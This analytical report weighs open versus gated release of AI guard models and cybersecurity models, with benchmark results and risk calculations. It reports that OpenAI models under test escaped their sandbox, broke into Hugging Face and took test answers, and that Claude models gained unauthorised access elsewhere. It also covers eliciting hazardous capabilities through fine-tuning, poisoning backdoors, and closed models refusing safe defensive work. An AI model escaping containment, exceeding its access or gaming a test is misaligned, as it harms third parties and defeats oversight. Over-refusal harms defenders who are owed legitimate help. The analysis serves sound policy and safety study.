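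Harmful requests are already easy to obtain. The WildGuard training set contains many, and Angell and colleagues used an established set of 313 in their experiments. Anyone who wants more can write them or have a language model do so, as WildGuard's makers did. Withholding another 10,000 ordinary requests would therefore hinder attackers very little, and it would hurt small defenders more because they need labels as well as text.

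Shevlane and Dafoe object to the argument that a publication does no harm because similar work is already out or soon will be. If every researcher reasons this way, the field may publish a great deal that it should have withheld. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This reply is strong for new and specialised material, such as detailed answers in a hazardous science. It is less convincing for ordinary abusive messages, because no agreement among researchers can withdraw the copies already in circulation.

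Gated release is a compromise between publishing a dataset and withholding it. The owner announces the dataset but gives copies only to people who apply, identify themselves, explain their purpose and accept conditions, such as not passing it on. Waibl and colleagues put their benchmark data behind this kind of check. A team can also divide its data by risk, publishing harmless and borderline examples, requiring a simple application for harmful requests, and sharing harmful answers only with groups that need them. Outsiders could still check most of the guard's training.

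Grover's developers published the code but at first made other researchers request the larger model's weights by email. They released the weights to everyone several months later. In the same year, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Access by request works best for material that outsiders cannot easily recreate, and a single recipient can defeat it by sharing a copy. It also favours applicants from well-known institutions, though a small forum in a neglected language may need the data more.

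Public data and weights can also expose defenders to tampering. Zingg and colleagues report that a few altered examples can plant a hidden weakness in a model and that inspection often misses those examples. Someone could also share an altered copy of a popular guard under the original's name. Users can detect a false copy by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, with the one the developer published. The hash doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on altered data.

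### A method with no direction

Distillation trains a student model to imitate its teacher's outputs, whatever they are, and the loss function has no term for harm. The same procedure can teach a student to recognise threats, write software or flag criticism of a government minister. Its purpose depends on which teacher and prompts people choose and how they decide to use the student.

Attackers therefore learn little that is new from a published method for building a guard model. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate training method, even in the statement that accuses three Chinese companies of misusing it. Access to a strong teacher model is harder to get than the method, and a paper about guard models cannot provide it.

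A more serious risk comes from teacher models that give useful technical answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous domain.

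This result applies to distillation in general and has little to do with safety tools. The training data consisted of ordinary technical answers, not a guard's labels or a chat model's refusals. A label such as "not allowed" contains no technical knowledge, and a short refusal contains almost none. A company that distils a general science assistant for innocent reasons could create more of this risk than a charity that distils a guard. Banning open guards would leave this risk unchanged and remove a tool that defenders use.

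Safety projects are more likely to produce material that helps attackers when the teacher model writes long explanations. An explanation of why a text is dangerous may contain more technical detail than a label, particularly if the subject is specialised. One precaution is to keep explanations short. Sreedhar and colleagues found that this makes the student model less accurate on custom policies, but that loss may be worth accepting for hazardous subjects.

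It is hard to prevent this transfer with a safeguard that examines one answer at a time, because each answer looks harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that closed providers could vet customers who want advanced scientific help, and that developers of open models could test for such gains before release. They consider neither solution perfect. Vetting would also affect honest developers of guard models, who already face tighter identity checks.

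The researchers published their general finding but omitted their exact tasks and some of the prompts, and they informed model developers in advance. They argued that keeping the whole result secret would not stop adversaries from finding the same weakness. This is a sensible way to apply the openness principle to a method, because defenders need to know that a risk exists but seldom need every detail of how to produce it.

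### The guard as censor

A censor can use a guard without defeating it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model can enforce "your own written standards", and contrasts it with guards that have built-in categories of harm. A ministry could write a policy against criticism of its officials, and the guard would apply it much as it applies a forum's rule against threats. At the benchmark price of $0.079 per 1,000 short messages, checking a billion posts would cost about $79,000. A company that hosts the guard could refuse to serve the ministry, but nobody can stop the ministry from running the weights on its own machines.

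The freedom that helps the censor is also the main reason everyone else wants these tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that organisations should be free to study, modify and use critical safety technology. ROOST promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, so it is not neutral, but its argument is good. A support forum for people who self-harm needs different rules from a children's game, and neither should need OpenAI's permission to change them. A guard with fixed categories would be less convenient for a censor but only slightly safer, since a determined censor could retrain it on different labels.

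Distillation can serve censorship even without an open guard model. DeepSeek may have used it this way when it asked Claude for what Anthropic calls "censorship-safe alternatives" to political questions. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, but it only inferred that they wanted the answers as training data. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, so its interpretation deserves some caution.

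If the inference is correct, the result would be harder to notice than ordinary moderation. People can often tell when their post disappears, but someone who asks a chatbot about a dissident and gets a bland answer may not realise that the developer trained it to avoid the subject. This kind of adversarial distillation needs access to a closed teacher model, so withholding open guards would not prevent it.

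Large states with strong AI companies can already build their own censorship tools, so they gain little from a free one. A free tool probably helps smaller governments, employers and platforms more, when they want to suppress criticism but lack the skill to train a classifier. There is little direct evidence of how often they use open guards this way, and private use would be hard to detect.

### Weights, data and method compared

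In an ordinary release, the weights help both attackers and defenders most, followed by the training data and then the method. Harmful answers in the training data are an exception, because in a hazardous field they could help an attacker more than the guard model's weights would.

| What the developer publishes | Help to defenders | Help to attackers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's weights | High: operators can use the guard at once | Moderate: easier to find weaknesses in that guard and perhaps in similar ones, and a ready-made tool for censors | High for defenders, moderate for attackers |
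| Harmful requests, with labels | Considerable: teams can retrain and check guards | Low: similar requests are easy to find or write | Fairly high |
| Harmful answers | Considerable for guards that check responses | From low to high, depending on the content | Low without seeing the data |
| Method for training a guard | Moderate, but useful for longer because teams can repeat it with new teachers | Low: distillation is already common knowledge | High for guards, but not for methods that transfer hazardous skills |

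The judgement that open weights help defenders has the strongest support, because open guards already perform well on benchmarks of ordinary moderation. The judgement about attackers rests largely on experiments with chat models rather than guards. A direct test would compare how often equally skilled people, given the same amount of time, get past a guard with public weights and the same guard behind a monitored service.

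An open guard probably helps a forum or a bank more than it helps attackers, since many operators would otherwise have a worse guard or none, and they can add other checks. This is much less certain when the guard is the main barrier between the public and a model that could help with mass-casualty weapons. A single successful attack could then matter more than thousands of correctly blocked messages, so even the modest advantage attackers might gain from studying the weights could be too much.

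## What changes when the defensive skill is cybersecurity?

A guard model only labels messages, but a model that can find software flaws does work that intruders want done. Attackers can use it directly instead of studying how to get past it.

### Where repair and attack part ways

Suppose the bank wants to check the software behind its website. An engineer or a model reads the code for mistakes, works out whether anything a visitor sends could reach one, and then tries to trigger it. A successful attempt is a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. An intruder with the same code would take the same steps in the same order.

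After the demonstration, the bank's work differs from the intruder's. The bank has to write a patch, a change that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and install it on every affected machine. The intruder has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to achieve something useful, such as control of the server.

The demonstration is the awkward step because defenders and attackers both want it. It convinces a program's maintainers that a report is worth their time, and rerunning it after the repair shows whether the patch worked. But demonstrations vary in how much work they leave for an intruder, from nearly all of it to almost none.

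*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this difference. It takes 430 tasks from existing sets of known flaws and security puzzles and splits each into three phases, for a total of 1,290 requests. In the analysis phase, a model receives the code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the next phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate it. In the last, it has to write an exploit. For example, for a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language used by many websites, an analysis describes the faulty error handling, a demonstration makes PHP crash, and a public exploit gives an attacker control of the server.

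Three security experts rated how far each demonstration would take an attacker, on a scale from 1 to 4. A level 1 demonstration shows only that the faulty code can be reached, while a level 4 demonstration already does the harm or would after a trivial change. Saebo and colleagues count levels 1 and 2 as safe to help with and levels 3 and 4 as risky. They also count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky, so the benchmark has 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

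To check the scale, they asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working demonstration to start from:

| Level of the demonstration | Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: without / with | MiMo V2.6 Pro: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 / 17 | 11 / 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 / 26 | 21 / 26 |

The demonstrations helped both models and greatly reduced their token use. The researchers drew the line between levels 2 and 3 because they saw a jump there, but the line is still blurred. Pairs of experts agreed on which side of it a demonstration belonged 82% of the time, so a model that perfectly followed one expert's judgement would disagree with another's on about 18% of demonstrations.

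### Closed models that refuse nearly everything

Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones. The models that most reliably refused risky requests also refused many safe ones. Five of the closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The results for demonstrations alone show how little the models took the level of risk into account:

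| Model | Lower-risk demonstrations refused | Higher-risk demonstrations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none |

The refusal rates of 28% to 62% on safe requests partly reflect the researchers' decision to count 157 lower-risk demonstrations as safe. These make up 27% of the safe requests, so any model that refuses all demonstrations has a refusal rate of at least 27%. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end of the range, refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, and a bank could use it to review code with hardly any trouble. Opus 5.5, at the high end, refused nearly half of them, which is a more serious fault because explaining a flaw in code the user has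 supplied is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

None of the ten models did better than a rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else. A model's score is the share of safe requests it accepts plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus one. The rule scores 0.733 and GPT-6 Astra scores 0.724.

Almost all of the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from outside the models, either from filters run by the provider or from an automatic switch to a weaker model. A provider can therefore lift most of them for a chosen customer without retraining anything. On a subset of 50 tasks, giving a legitimate reason, such as working on a security team, did not make Opus 5.5 accept more safe requests. It accepted 53% when the user gave no reason and between 37% and 51% when the user gave a legitimate one.

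Each open-weight model refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. On the part of the benchmark that the researchers could check automatically, these models succeeded at 62% to 68% of safe requests and 59% to 64% of risky ones, so they help defenders and intruders almost equally. However, the flaws were already known, and the model received a description of each one before writing an exploit. Success rates against a well-defended company's live systems would probably be much lower.

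### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open models and datasets. Hugging Face urgently needed defensive cybersecurity help, and closed models would not give it.

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could write exploits. It had reduced their refusals and left its usual filters off to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software there and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without being told to attack anyone, broke into its systems and took answers from its production database. OpenAI thinks they were fixated on solving the test.

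Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the company's account of an intrusion into its systems. The intruder obtained passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion.

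The security team then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent them to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they included the intruder's real commands, which the analysis required. In Hugging Face's words, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the days Hugging Face would normally expect.

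Running the model locally had another advantage. The records contained stolen credentials, and none of them left the company's own systems.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to understand it. In its account, Hugging Face credits the model only with analyzing the attack afterwards and does not say which model sorted the alerts.

At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. It suggested either a closed model that someone had tricked or an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. They were closed models whose restrictions OpenAI itself had loosened, so this break-in does not show that open weights help intruders. It was also not the only such accident. According to Aspen Digital, a policy programme that reviewed the events of the summer,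 Anthropic then checked its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models is hurting software security. At the least, it is strong evidence that a filter that screens requests by their content will block a defender whose evidence consists of attacks. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but did not conclude that closed services should drop their safeguards.

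The incident is much weaker evidence for distillation. GLM-5.2 is a large general model that nobody had trained specifically to investigate break-ins. Hugging Face didn't compare it with a closed model with its filters off, so the closed models might have done the job better if their providers had allowed it. Hugging Face also has the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice. A hospital or small charity usually has neither, so a small model distilled for this kind of analysis could be valuable to them. The incident shows a need for such a model, but someone would still have to test whether it can do the work.

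Anthropic has accused Z.AI of copying the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models. If the accusation is right and GLM-5.2 was among the models that benefited, then Hugging Face, after the authorised services had turned it away, relied on a model whose skill came partly from adversarial distillation.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Closed developers have responded with trusted-access programmes. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Daybreak, soon after the break-in. In August, OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent, Project Glasswing, began in April with about 50 organisations.

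| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters | Anyone not yet approved, and teams whose data cannot leave their systems |
| Daybreak Red | Approved teams doing advanced research on flaws, exploits or authorised test attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with extra security training and far fewer refusals | The same groups, and most ordinary defenders |
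| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations that build or run critical software and meet Anthropic's security requirements | Claude Mythos models, which Anthropic does not release to the public | Small organisations, independent researchers and anyone Anthropic has not selected |

Blue is meant for most defenders and covers incident response, code review and checking patches. It would presumably have let Hugging Face analyse its records, since filters had blocked the analysis, but it doesn't remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Red. An earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

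Those figures understate Blue's usefulness because they come from a test of the riskiest work, which Blue isn't designed for. The share of ordinary incident-response requests that succeed through Blue would be more informative. Red isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

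OpenAI controls access to both tiers by verifying identities, monitoring use and requiring customers to attest that their work is authorised. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. These are reasonable conditions for a tool this powerful, and OpenAI admits that relaxing the safeguards adds risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse. But vetted access mainly helps those who expected to need it, because a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night has no time to apply.

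Anthropic chose its partners more narrowly. The first group included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, these came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecommunications and healthcare organisations, which the first group largely lacked.

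Partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, 12.5 times the price of GPT-6.1-Sol. Anthropic offset part of this cost with up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It widened access again in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model was available inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product, and would be added to other companies' security tools. Smaller firms can therefore use some of the model's cybersecurity capabilities without becoming partners. Direct access remained narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

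Even an approved customer can suddenly lose access to a closed model. In June the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Mythos 5 after reports that someone could get around its safeguards, and Anthropic made the model unavailable. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of an open model such as GLM-5.2 in this way. A security team could sensibly use a closed model for the hardest work and keep a copy of an open one so that it always has a model available.

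### Why exact reasoning matters more here

Neither programme gives defenders a model they can keep. To get one with a closed model's skill, they would have to distil the closed model, ideally from its reasoning traces. In an experiment that OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, some student models learned coding and defensive security work from exact traces, and others learned from high-level summaries. All the students then had a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. O’Shei reports that the students trained on exact traces did better, but not by how much. In Anthropic's similar comparison on ordinary programming problems, the gap was 8.6 points.

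Guard models gain much less from reasoning than models that look for software flaws, probably because a guard only has to give a one-word verdict on one message. Finding a flaw in a large program involves following many leads, dropping most of them and repeatedly checking the rest. A summary of that reasoning tends to report the lead that worked and leave out how the model decided to abandon the others, which may be what a student model most needs to learn.

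The experiment supports distillation for defenders, since it suggests that a small security company could train a noticeably better model from the traces than from summaries. It also supports hiding the traces, because training on defensive work may also make a student better at attack. CNAS adds that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, and a malicious one could ask only harmless-looking questions about protecting software.

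OpenAI draws the second conclusion and holds that exact traces should be protected for the sake of cybersecurity. How far that is justified depends on how much offensive skill a student model gains from defensive traces. Running such students through CyberDualEval's exploit phase before and after training would measure this directly. If they improved at analysis but hardly at exploits, the case for giving vetted defenders the traces would be much stronger.

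Hiding closed models' reasoning traces hurts defenders less than it first appears to, because open-weight teachers write out their reasoning in full. A security company that uses one loses the difference in capability between the best closed model and the best open one. The UK AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital. Intruders can make the same substitution with the same loss, which somewhat weakens the case for hiding the traces.

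### Wide access or a head start

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues for making strong security models widely available. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts a new capability and how quickly, and that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less for them. They are also unlikely to rely on closed models, whose providers monitor use, when they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model that is only months behind.

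CyberDualEval supports his last point. The three open-weight models it tested rarely refused, and they wrote working exploits or risky demonstrations in about three-fifths of the cases the researchers could check. Restricting closed models cannot remove that capability. But open models have not caught up entirely, and the dispute is about the remaining gap. UK and US government evaluators found that Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model released in July, was better at security tasks than GLM-5.2 but still well below the best closed models.

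Saxe also wrote, in a piece published on 1 July, that the predicted crisis had not arrived and that AI had mostly improved existing kinds of attack. Hugging Face disclosed its incident about two weeks later. The same month, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent. Two incidents are not a crisis, and one of them was a laboratory accident, but they make Saxe's argument that "the sky is not falling" harder to defend.

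Saxe argues for open American models because he expects defenders to run Chinese ones on important machines if American companies stop publishing strong weights. He considers that riskier than giving attackers a better tool. Hugging Face has already run a Chinese model on its most sensitive records. Using its own machines kept those records from going to Z.AI, but would not have protected the company from a hidden weakness in the weights. Saxe doesn't estimate how likely such a weakness is, so his claim that this risk "dramatically outweighs" the risk of helping attackers is largely a judgement.

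The laboratories prefer staged access, which lets the people who maintain important software find and repair its flaws while few others have a model that could find them. OpenAI describes a narrowing window in which trusted defenders can prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. The laboratories accept Saxe's point that the capability will spread, and want to use the months before it does. Staged access also benefits the companies that sell it, so the argument for it needs careful examination, though it may still be right.

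A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. If they spend six months finding flaws but fix very few, an attacker who then gets a comparable model can find the same flaws still open.

### Repair as the bottleneck

Aspen Digital argues that this is what has been happening. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which a great deal of other software depends on. By 22 May the results were:

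| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the shortfall is due to timing. The project had been running for only about six weeks, and by convention whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maintainers up to 90 days before making it public. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the count.

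The project had produced about twelve patches a week. At that rate, repairing all 1,587 confirmed flaws would take two and a half years. Even if maintainers worked five times as fast, repairs would take six months, which is most or all of a four-to-seven-month head start. The list of flaws also keeps growing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system.

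A patch also has to reach the people who use the software. According to data cited by Aspen Digital, the average time from a flaw's announcement to its first use in an attack is under a day. For flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers, the median time to a full repair has risen from 32 days to 43. The figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap between a day and six weeks is too large for that to explain.

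Aspen Digital reports repairs and days but not dollar costs, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Assume that an engineer takes one hour to check a possible flaw and a day to repair a confirmed one, and that engineer time costs $100 an hour. Checking all 23,019 possible flaws would then cost about $2.3 million, and repairing the 1,587 serious ones about $1.3 million. If one scan of a project uses five million input tokens and half a million output tokens, it would cost about $190 at Mythos Preview's prices, or $190,000 for a thousand projects. Scanning each project ten times would cost about half as much as the checking and repairs.

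The assumptions could easily be off severalfold in either direction. A serious flaw in old code can take weeks to repair, but models can do some of the checking and draft some of the patches. Money may not be the main limit, because a project may have only one or two people who understand the code well enough to approve a change. Still, the calculation suggests that Anthropic's first commitments were badly balanced, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations. The $35 million fund for open-source security it announced in August fits the problem better if it pays for maintainers' time.

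This weakens both sides of the argument about access. Giving a strong model to everyone would send the same maintainers more reports, many from people who can't tell a real flaw from a false one. Giving it to a chosen few produces fewer and better reports, but maintainers still have to deal with them. Aspen Digital wants the US government to put less effort into restricting models and more into helping the operators of critical services, including training people to judge a model's output.

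Saxe's position is stronger for software that the defender controls. The bank doesn't need an outside maintainer to change its own website, so it can fix a flaw the same week it finds it. Several of the weaknesses he most wants defenders to remove, such as exposed administration pages and accounts protected only by a password, don't need a new patch. Wide access to models is likely to help most with this kind of work, and a small open model would also be most useful here.

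### Small open security models

In late July Cisco released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that search a company's code for flaws. Cisco offers them only to verified defenders, but any recipient could defeat this gated release by sharing a copy.

A modest model may perform better than its size suggests if it has a good harness, the software that connects a model to tools, files and a record of its earlier work. Aspen Digital describes how the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness to repeat some of Mythos Preview's findings with older, publicly available Claude models. The start-up Aisle claims that widely available and open models in its own harness match or beat Mythos on some open-source code. These results probably overstate what the smaller models can do, because Aisle sells security software and a flaw is easier to find again once someone has shown roughly where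 to look. They still suggest that a defender without access to the best model should work on the harness before trying to distil a better student.

Like most of these tools, Antares looks for flaws, a skill that intruders also use and that defenders are now least short of. A distiller who wanted to help defenders more than intruders would choose later tasks, where the two groups' work differs: deciding which reports are real, writing patches (which are of little use to an intruder), testing that a patch breaks nothing, and reading the records of a break-in, as Hugging Face did.

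The separation would be incomplete, because a model has to understand a flaw to repair it, and a patch shows where the flaw was. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general ability to understand and change complex software. If that is right, a student model that became very good at repairs would probably also get better at finding flaws, and its developer would need to measure by how much before publishing the weights.

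## How should a developer decide what to release, and to whom?

Almost any defensive tool gives some help to attackers, so a developer that refused to help them at all would publish almost nothing. It is more useful to compare only those defenders and attackers who would lack the tool without the release.

### Marginal risk as a calculation

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies this reasoning to open models in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainty. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies the paper reviews left out part of this analysis.

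In February 2024, they also applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because they knew of no attackers who had used open models this way. The method still holds, but the risk needs to be reassessed because open-weight models can now write working exploits for many known flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count the cost of withholding a model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, supplies much of what is missing by comparing the gains to each group. A simplified version of the calculation is

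$$V = n_D\,u_D\,b - n_A\,u_A\,h - I$$

$n_D$ is the number of defenders who would use the tool, $u_D$ is the share of them who would otherwise lack an equivalent, and $b$ is the average benefit to each. $n_A$ and $u_A$ are the same quantities for attackers, and $h$ is the added harm from each. $I$ is the expected harm from being unable to withdraw the tool. If $V$ is positive, release does more good than harm.

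The shares $u_D$ and $u_A$ fall over time as people find substitutes. In Commey's model, a group finds them at a rate $\lambda$, and the share still without one after $t$ years is

$$u = e^{-\lambda t}$$

In Commey's model, defenders obtain substitutes at a baseline rate of 0.70 a year, and sophisticated attackers, who can steal or distil a model, do so at 0.95. After a year of restriction, 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, compared with 39% of these attackers, so restriction would have held back defenders more. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for substitutes, so nearly all of them would gain from a release. The rates are assumptions, not measurements, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some set of assumptions.

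Substitutes reduce both $u_A$ and $u_D$. A company may defend a release by saying that similar models are already available, which implies that $u_A$ is small. But $u_D$ is then probably small too, in which case the release does little good.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so one way to estimate $I$ is to multiply the chance that the developer will later want to withdraw the tool by the damage that a withdrawal would have prevented. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, presents this permanence as an advantage and calls gpt-oss-safeguard a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". It does benefit forums, because a forum that has downloaded its guard cannot lose it the way Perspective's users will lose their service on 31 December. Permanence therefore adds to $b$ as well as to $I$.

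### Small steps and moving baselines

Releases that each look acceptable can add up to a large risk. If each developer compares its model only with the one before, it may see just a 5% increase in total risk, but twenty such increases leave the risk 2.65 times as high as it began. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk.

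A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, also argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add 10% a month. Its moral objection is that a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly is not excused by another laboratory being equally careless. This reasoning is persuasive when a company adds a dangerous capability to the world, but much less so when it releases a content guard, which adds little danger.

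The result also depends on the baseline. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other open-weight models did about as well. The release therefore added little to what those open models already offered, but the same score would look far more worrying compared with the technology of a few years earlier.

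Before that release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says this approach seems sensible but objects that the existing models used for comparison keep changing and that the approach relies on OpenAI's own judgement. The test was still better than none, because it measured what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

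Using a rival's model as the baseline is riskier still. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison. A company might weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, but it can't easily verify what that model can do or how well protected it is. A regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because another airline had a worse safety record. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them.

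Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison made at release can go out of date when people retrain the model, and they propose fixed triggers for repeating it. The developer could respond to a bad result by tightening access to a hosted model, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can only warn defenders and use the result to inform the next release.

A developer should therefore check whether $V$ is positive and whether the total risk stays below a limit that doesn't change with each release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release tied to "concrete, testable safety criteria", with no release at all for a model that cannot meet them.

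### Five degrees of openness

Developers can choose between full secrecy and full openness:

| What the developer offers | Who gains | Who is excluded | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Teams able to rebuild the tool | Operators without the skill, data or money to do so | Nothing in the paper, but nobody has the tool itself |
| Hosted service | Anyone the developer accepts, including small operators without their own processors | People who can't share their data, and researchers who need the weights | Almost everything: it can change the tool, close accounts or end the service |
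| Weights for vetted users | Approved organisations, including those with private data | Unknown, small or hurried applicants | Future approvals, but not copies already sent |
| Public weights, gated data | All operators, and approved researchers who want to retrain or check the tool | Unapproved researchers | Future access to the data, but not the weights |
| Everything open | Everyone, including people who want to rebuild or adapt the tool | Only those without the skill or equipment | Almost nothing |

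The biggest change is between the second row and the third, where the developer gives up control of the copies. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 model, released in 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may use downloaded weights are hard to enforce.

A developer can move down the table later but can't reliably move back up. That is a good reason to start near the top when it expects to learn something important soon. It may, for example, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. Commey calls this a defender-first window, and it works only if those defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate $\mu$, attackers find substitutes at a rate $\lambda_S$, and the window lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success for one defender is

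$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With a six-month window and the baseline rate for attackers, a defender who needs six months on average has a 52% chance. One who needs two years has an 18% chance, and doubling the window raises that only to 26%. Helping defenders work faster would achieve more than lengthening the window.

### Three worked cases

**All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.** They compare publishing a tool with keeping it private, over one year:

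| | Content guard | Collection of harmful prompts | Model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders who would use it | 3,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Share who would otherwise lack an equivalent | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Benefit to each | $2,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$1.8 million** | **$300,000** | **$50 million** |
| Attackers who would use it | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 skilled, 2,000 opportunistic |
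| Share who would otherwise lack an equivalent | 80% | 2% | 40% of skilled, all opportunistic |
| Added harm from each | $500 | $500 | $200,000 skilled, $5,000 opportunistic |
| **Total added harm** | **$400,000** | **$50,000** | **$26 million** |
| Cost of being unable to withdraw it | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| **Net value of release** | **+$1.3 million** | **+$240,000** | **+$14 million** |

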